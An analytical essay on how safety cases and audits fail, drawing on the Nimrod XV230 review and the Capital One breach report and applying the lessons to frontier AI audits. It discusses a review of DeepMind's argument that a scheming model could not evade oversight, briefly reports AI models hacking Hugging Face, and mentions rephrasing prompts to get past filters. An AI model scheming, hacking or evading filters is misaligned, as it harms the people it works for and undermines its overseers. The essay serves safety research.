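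For a military aircraft, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to fly patrols and refuel in the air. To support this claim, engineers list the hazards, or potential sources of harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm from each would be. They remove each hazard if they can and otherwise reduce the risk. The usual British test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The engineers then attach evidence, such as drawings, inspections and failure records.

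The main claim holds only if the argument covers every serious hazard. One unassessed serious hazard leaves the claim unsupported, however good the paperwork is for the rest. A reviewer also has to decide whether each remaining risk is acceptable, which is a judgement of adequacy.

### The fire on XV230

The aircraft, XV230, entered service in October 1969. Like other Nimrods, it had a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to SPE, a petroleum engineers' society, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay beside one of the tanks.

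On September 2, 2006, XV230 refuelled in the air during a mission over Afghanistan. Fuel probably overflowed into the bay and ignited on the hot duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary. Haddon-Cave blamed three design decisions: the original duct in about 1969, an extension of the hot-air system in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

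### How the hazard became "Tolerable"

The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the defence company that had absorbed the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team managed the work and carried out the third phase.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and some were both. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was one of these. BAE had therefore identified the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, but had not properly assessed it.

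At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved. The project team and QinetiQ both signed off the work. The project team then rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

In November 2004, four months before the project team completed the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The team's leader later told the inquest that the team had made mistakes in the hazard assessment. According to Army Technology, he called the placement of fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

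A purely procedural audit could have stopped the sign-off in 2004, because anyone could have counted the hazards marked "Open". It could also have reported that the project team was not following its own safety management plan. But once the team had classed H73 as "Tolerable", the same count would have included it among the hazards dealt with. A reviewer could then have objected only by asking why a hot duct so close to fuel was tolerable.

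### What QinetiQ had to judge, and what it read

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to ask that kind of question. Haddon-Cave criticised it for not checking that BAE had rated the risks appropriately and had included evidence of how it would reduce them. The first check is clearly substantive, and the second becomes substantive once the reviewer considers how good the evidence is.

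The role was badly defined, though, and QinetiQ never clarified it. The project team also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Nimrod is therefore a test of a mandate that was substantive but vague. A precise contract might have made the omissions harder to overlook.

QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists QinetiQ's task manager among those at fault, for signing off reports he had not read or approving their sign-off.

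In this respect, QinetiQ did less than PwC, which had at least tested Facebook's controls. QinetiQ had a broader mandate, but this made no difference because QinetiQ did not examine the work it was supposed to judge.

### Why nobody objected

Lack of expertise explains some of the failure, mainly at the MOD. The project team gave the task to a relatively junior person, who was not supervised enough and would have found it hard to challenge the aircraft's manufacturer. Inexperience explains much less of QinetiQ's failure. An engineer might need experience to dispute a fire-risk rating, but not to read the report and notice that many of its entries recommended "further work".

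Time and money were short as well. BAE rushed its work and cut corners. The MOD's logistics organisation was trying to reduce its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave thought repeated cuts and reorganisations had distracted it from airworthiness. But the safety case took nearly four years, so someone at QinetiQ had enough time to read the reports.

Relations between the three organisations made it easier not to check the analysis. The project team relied on BAE to produce it, and in Haddon-Cave's words "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ was advising the project team, so to object it would have had to tell its customer not to accept work the customer believed was complete. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", which could mean it was reluctant to cause trouble. But QinetiQ had not read the reports, so it cannot have suppressed objections to them. At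 most, a wish to please the customer made it willing to sign without reading them.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This belief would explain the failures of all three organisations. To people who held it, the safety case could only confirm that the aircraft was safe, and checking the details seemed unimportant.

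Thirty years of flying is real but weak evidence about rare accidents. It was even weaker for the Nimrod because the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half that time. The people involved also relied on their confidence in the conclusion instead of assessing the argument. METR avoided this mistake with Anthropic's report on automated research, agreeing that the risk was very low but rejecting the argument for it.

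BAE's concealment made the assumption harder to correct, but it does not excuse the other two organisations, because they had BAE's reports and could have found the gaps by reading them.

### Recommendations and replies

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations. He wanted an independent authority to regulate military airworthiness, clearer responsibilities for the MOD and its contractors, and a culture in which people ask questions. He also criticised safety cases more generally. The shortcomings Aerossurance lists include cases written to produce the desired answer, and audits that examine how a safety case was produced but not the safety case itself.

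To change this, he proposed bringing the work in-house and renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would direct attention to what could go wrong, whereas "safety case" suggests that the author's job is to show that everything is fine. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises his six principles for these documents, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". A shorter document is easier to read, which would have removed one excuse for not reading it. Writing it in-house would put the analysis closer to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. They might still share the belief that the aircraft is safe anyway, so an outsider would need to review the document.

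The government accepted much of this. Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised again to the families on the day of publication and said that Haddon-Cave had identified areas "where we have failed in our duty", according to WiredGov. DE&S, the MOD's equipment and support organisation, counts the creation of the Military Aviation Authority among the most significant results. But Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD reviewed the idea of Risk Cases and rejected it.

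The companies were more guarded. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would try to learn from it. BAE said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. BAE's doubt was reasonable, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so investigators had to rely on photographs and recording equipment recovered from the site. However, British and American air-safety agencies confirmed the main conclusions. The criticism of the safety case also does not depend on the cause of the fire, because BAE had left 40% of the hazards open whatever caused it. Haddon-Cave called BAE "a company in denial", according to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

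A critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the failings began before the MOD's 1998 reorganisation and that the project team leader should have inherited an up-to-date safety case. If so, Haddon-Cave may have blamed some individuals too much, but QinetiQ still signed off reports it had not read.

### Getting reviewers to challenge an AI safety case

Feakins and colleagues draw on Haddon-Cave's idea of "paper safety", meaning safety documents that only confirm what everyone already believes. They worry that safety cases for frontier AI are becoming paper safety too. In most of these cases, developers argue that a finished model is safe because their tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers in other industries are expected to show that their design decisions made the system safe, and to keep updating the argument until the system is retired. The Nimrod's safety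 case was also an afterthought, begun more than 30 years after XV230 entered service.

They propose that AI developers identify hazards from the start of development, track each one in a hazard log, and name someone to decide whether to accept any remaining risk. The developer would set out the argument as a diagram linking each claim to its evidence, so that a reviewer could question individual steps and find gaps more easily. But BAE had also listed H73, so a hazard log helps only if someone reads it and can delay the decision.

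More practical advice on how to challenge an argument comes from research that does not cite Nimrod. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the safety case authors' natural tendency to look for support. Each of the six reviewers first read the safety case alone. Together, they then worked out for themselves how the system could cause a disaster, listed "defeaters" (reasons why a step in the argument might fail) and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case did not justify deployment.

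DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody was trying to hide anything. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers themselves defined severe economic harm as more than $1 billion. Both failures were also accidents, and a saboteur might behave differently. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage, so DeepMind needs a better argument.

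The review took about four person-months. The team noticed many of the concerns when they first read the safety case, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. Reading the document independently before discussing it also mattered. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment, so it is unclear whether their objections could have changed a decision.

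In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written documents will produce plausible safety cases that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

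A similar test for reviewers would have immediately shown that QinetiQ's reviewers had not read the report, because they could not have explained it. Asking the project team what would keep leaked fuel away from the duct might also have exposed the error in the rating of H73. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. The tests could become a formality if companies start writing model answers.

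The Nimrod safety case is famous because it failed, so it cannot show how often reviews of adequacy fail, or that narrower reviews do better. It does show that reviewers asked to judge whether a safety case is adequate can fail to examine its substance.

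## The Capital One breach report: how liability changes what outside experts write

QinetiQ signed off work on the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. If a reviewer does read a safety case carefully and finds it inadequate, the company receives a written warning that people harmed later could use against it in court. Homewood and colleagues raise this concern even about compliance reviews, which may help to establish negligence if they show that a company was aware of potential harms "without appropriate responses". IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* makes a similar point about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Good red teaming produces extensive records, so a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to create them.

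Developers have more reason to fear liability than they used to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes a wave of lawsuits over harms from chatbots. This fear could be one reason a developer keeps its audits procedural, although Anthropic has not cited it. The best evidence of how it affects outside experts comes from cybersecurity, especially a 2019 data breach at Capital One, an American bank.

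### Negligence, discovery and privilege

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of reasonable care, fails to take that care and harms them as a result. Ramakrishnan, a law scholar at Yale, argues that this kind of law will largely govern frontier AI for now, because there is so little regulation of how developers build and release their models.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers would try to show that the developer knew, or should have known, that its safeguards were weak, and that a reasonable developer would have fixed them. An audit report from six months earlier that described the weakness and recommended a fix would help them show both. The hospital would still have to prove that the weakness led to the attack.

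In an American lawsuit, the hospital could ask for the report during discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant documents. The developer could refuse if the report had legal protection, which comes in two main kinds. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made for legal advice, including those with experts whom a lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, and a company can lose either by sharing a document too widely.

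### Why Capital One had to hand over the report

Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, had worked for Capital One since 2015. A January 2019 agreement required it to investigate any security incident and report on it, and the bank paid for this as a "business critical" expense. That July, Capital One confirmed that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the two signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The services were the same, but Mandiant would now take directions from the lawyers and send its report to them.

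The first customers sued within days, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). When they asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One claimed work-product protection. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the claim in May 2020, and a district judge agreed in June (*In re: Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

The court asked whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which nobody disputed. It also asked whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit. Capital One said no, because an ordinary business investigation would have focused on fixing the problem. The judge found this argument "hollow". The old and new agreements covered identical services, and Mandiant would have had to work out what caused the breach under either.

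Capital One's handling of the report also counted against the bank. It paid Mandiant first from the existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled those payments as legal expenses. About 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant received copies. The court took this as evidence that Capital One needed the report for its business and its regulators as well as for its lawyers.

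The plaintiffs gained an expert account of how the attacker got in, which defences failed and what the bank should change. Without it, their own experts would have had to reconstruct the breach from logs and other records. But the ruling did not decide whether Capital One had been negligent. A protective order also limited how the plaintiffs could use the report, so the public did not get to read it. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* notes that the magistrate judge also turned down, for the time being, the plaintiffs' request for related material from the investigation.

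Capital One warned that the ruling would encourage companies to stop keeping experts on retainer, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The court replied that companies could still protect a report by using a different firm, a different scope of work or a separate team. Lawyers adopted some of these methods, but many also took the simpler step of having no report written.

### What lawyers told researchers

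For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews, each 30 to 60 minutes long, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. They took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer received written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in 25% or fewer afterwards. An investigator said that fewer than 5% of cases now produce a written report, because a formal report would have to "document all the screw ups".

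When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped shape it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and several wanted no written recommendations. One lawyer explained that a client might make only three of nine recommended changes. If one of the other six would have prevented the next breach, the report would be excellent evidence for the plaintiffs.

Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the company's defences had been good. Companies with weak defences, which had the most to learn, were therefore the least likely to have a written account of what went wrong. If AI developers did the same, the available audit reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

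Investigators thought the lack of written reports made it harder for companies to improve. IT departments had no report to cite when arguing for a bigger budget, and lawyers sometimes garbled technical advice when they passed it on. One investigator pointed out that reading 7,000 internet addresses aloud over the phone was impractical. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, and some dismissed written recommendations as boilerplate or a sales pitch for more services.

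The study is good evidence that lawyers adopt these practices and of their reasons for doing so. It is weaker evidence of how common the practices are or how much the Capital One ruling contributed to them, a limitation that Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge in interview research generally. They also did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches. They suspect that lawyers exaggerate the danger, because most incidents never lead to a lawsuit and a focus on confidentiality keeps lawyers in charge of the response.

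### Annual audits come before the harm

Mandiant investigated a breach that had already happened. The nearest equivalent in AI is the investigation at OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face. An annual audit is more like a routine security assessment, which American courts have treated differently from a breach investigation. The table shows some of the rulings Schwarcz and colleagues discuss.

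| Company | What the outside expert did | Protected? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Investigated a breach | No | Mandiant would have written much the same report anyway |
| Experian | Investigated a breach | Yes | The work was separate from Mandiant's earlier work, and the company's own response team did not get the full report |
| Target | Ran a second investigation of a breach for the company's lawyers | Yes | A separate investigation covered the business purpose |
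| Premera Blue Cross | Audited its technology before a breach | No | The audits were a normal business function |
| Arby's | Advised a lawyer before a breach on compliance with a security standard | Yes | The lawyer needed the expert solely to assess compliance |

None of these cases involved an AI audit, but Premera's suggests that a developer would struggle to protect a routine one, even if a lawyer supervised it. Under the Arby's ruling, procedural reviews may be easier to protect than technical tests. A lawyer might need an expert's help with the legal question of whether a developer is complying with a law, but whether a filter stops attacks is mainly an engineering question. Homewood and colleagues list privilege as an advantage of using a law firm for a compliance review. However, a developer cannot keep an audit confidential and also use it to reassure the public.

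Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that fear of disclosure discourages companies from looking for weaknesses through routine security assessments. A strong effect should be visible there, because companies can rarely protect these assessments from disclosure. Most interviewees thought the benefit of preventing a breach far outweighed the risk that an assessment would turn up in court. Some lawyers did interfere with the written assessments, though. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language", and another had a damning assessment left permanently in draft.

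The study therefore gives more reason to expect softer wording in AI audits than to expect fewer audits. Softer wording matters most in adequacy reviews, where changing "these safeguards are inadequate" to "these safeguards could be enhanced" may hide the main finding. Procedural findings, such as a test taking place three days late, are harder to soften.

### Exposure from each kind of audit

A procedural finding can also help a plaintiff. Suppose the developer in the hospital example had promised in its framework to test its safeguards every month, and had publicly announced that it was following the framework. A procedural auditor then finds that it missed the last four tests. The hospital could argue that the developer broke its own safety rule, and that the missed tests would have revealed the weakness. Investors or a consumer-protection agency could use the same finding to show that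 the announcement was misleading. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, advises companies to be cautious when discussing their commitment to AI best practices.

In Illinois, a procedural finding could cost a developer more than a substantive one, because failing to follow a framework is a violation there and having weak safeguards is not necessarily one. A developer that wanted to avoid all liability would have to avoid both kinds of audit or promise very little in its framework.

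An adequacy auditor might instead have reported that attackers could get past the filters by rephrasing their requests. If the developer ignored this warning, the report would be powerful evidence against it, and most of the added liability comes from this case. If it fixed the filters, the attack might fail and there would be no lawsuit. Even if the attacker found another way in, the developer could show that it had looked for weaknesses and dealt with the one it knew about. A reasonable developer might also reject a recommended fix that blocked many legitimate users, provided it recorded why.

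A developer that doesn't ask for an independent expert's opinion can still be sued, because negligence also covers dangers it should have known about. Its own test results, emails and risk assessments may be open to discovery. But it avoids having a clear statement from the expert on record, which is likely to persuade a judge or jury more than a spreadsheet of scores. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* argues that auditors with more data and computing power can be more confident in their findings. Such findings would be more useful to the developer, but also more damaging if it ignored them.

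Liability therefore does more to explain why a developer might want a narrow audit than to justify one. From the hospital's point of view, a developer that ignored a specific warning is exactly the kind of defendant that negligence law should cover.

### The auditor's own risk

Auditors can face lawsuits over both critical and favourable reports. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer suing over an honest but critical report that turned customers away or lowered the company's share price. People who relied on a favourable report might also sue if the model later caused harm. An auditor who charges $600,000 and misses a flaw that leads to $1 billion in damage could face a claim more than 1,600 times the size of the fee. A court might not award anything close to that amount, but auditors usually have far less money than developers. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn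 down the highest-risk systems, where an outside assessment would be most valuable.

A narrow scope only partly protects the auditor. An adequacy opinion covers more ground and can look foolish in hindsight, but the auditor can argue that it was reasonable at the time. If the auditor reports a test that never took place, the error is much easier to prove.

Accountants have another way to limit their liability, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant reports the result of each without giving an overall opinion. For example, the accountant might report selecting 30 of the year's 400 safeguard tests and finding complete records for 28. The accountant is responsible for doing the checks properly and reporting them accurately, while readers have to decide what the results mean.

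These checks don't have to be procedural. In the invented example of the hacking test, the developer could have agreed to let an outsider rerun the 100 tasks with more steps allowed, on a version of the model that does not refuse. The outsider would report a score of 62% and offer no view on whether the model was safe. Anyone who knew the threshold was 50% could see that the model had exceeded it. This format addresses much of the concern about giving opinions without standards and keeps the most important evidence.

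If the developer chooses all the checks, it can leave out the ones it expects to fail, as a company can when it writes its own list of controls. A regulator or an independent technical body could reduce this problem by setting a minimum list of checks. Readers may also mistake a page of satisfactory results for a verdict that the model is safe.

A facts-only report protects the developer less than it protects the auditor. Lawyers in the interview study often asked for such reports, but some courts treated the format as a sign that a report served an ordinary business purpose, so a plaintiff may have a good chance of obtaining it.

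### Who pays for each remedy

Making audits privileged would let auditors write bluntly, but most of the harm would fall on injured people. The hospital would lose the report and have to pay its own experts to rediscover the weakness, perhaps without access to the model as it was at the time. The public would learn only what the developer chose to publish. Schwarcz and colleagues oppose extending a new privilege to work done before an incident, partly because they found little evidence that disclosure discourages such work.

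They propose a privilege for investigations after a cyberattack. A company would keep the privilege even if it shared the report with insurers, auditors or regulators. In return, it would have to disclose standard information about the attack, and perhaps preserve technical evidence for plaintiffs. They also suggest limiting the use of later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, which American courts already do in other kinds of cases. This arrangement could work for AI incidents if plaintiffs got the evidence. Model logs and settings can change quickly, so a privilege without a duty to preserve them would leave injured people much worse off.

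Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect auditors and safety researchers from lawsuits, and from retaliation such as account suspension, if they test in good faith under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a new law. The hospital might lose a claim against an auditor who had met the conditions but missed the flaw. It should still be able to sue the developer, which usually has more money and more control over the model. The public would probably gain auditors for the riskiest systems, but lax conditions would also protect careless auditors.

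A liability shield for developers that agree to an audit would cost injured people much more. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The hospital could lose its claim against the developer because an unqualified auditor had audited the developer once.

Confidential reports to a regulator would let someone with power over the developer act before any harm occurred. American laws from 2015 and 2022 already let companies share information without giving up privilege, but only certain kinds of cybersecurity information and only with certain federal offices. Schwarcz and colleagues note that these laws also don't address companies' reluctance to document incidents in the first place. If reports were confidential, the hospital might never learn that one existed, and the public couldn't check whether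 the regulator had read it and responded.

Compulsory publication would be easiest on injured people, who would not have to fight for the report. It would also prevent a company from choosing not to have one. The payment card industry has a similar rule on a smaller scale: a certified investigator must examine a breach of card data and report to the industry's council. Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain that report, though it successfully protected its lawyers' separate investigation.

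The main drawback of compulsory publication is that reports would become less candid. Lawyers who tone down private assessments would have even more reason to tone down public ones, and auditors would have to leave out details that could help attackers. Illinois will require publication but lets developers redact, and METR carried out its first review of automated research under a developer's veto. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the company publishes a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

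For annual audits, the best combination is probably a published summary, a full report for the regulator and a safe harbour for the auditor, with no new privilege for the developer. The summary should give the results of specific tests, because a score is harder to soften than an opinion. It should also include the developer's response to each recommendation. A developer that had fixed a weakness, or had a good reason not to, would then have evidence, dating from before any lawsuit, that it took reasonable care.
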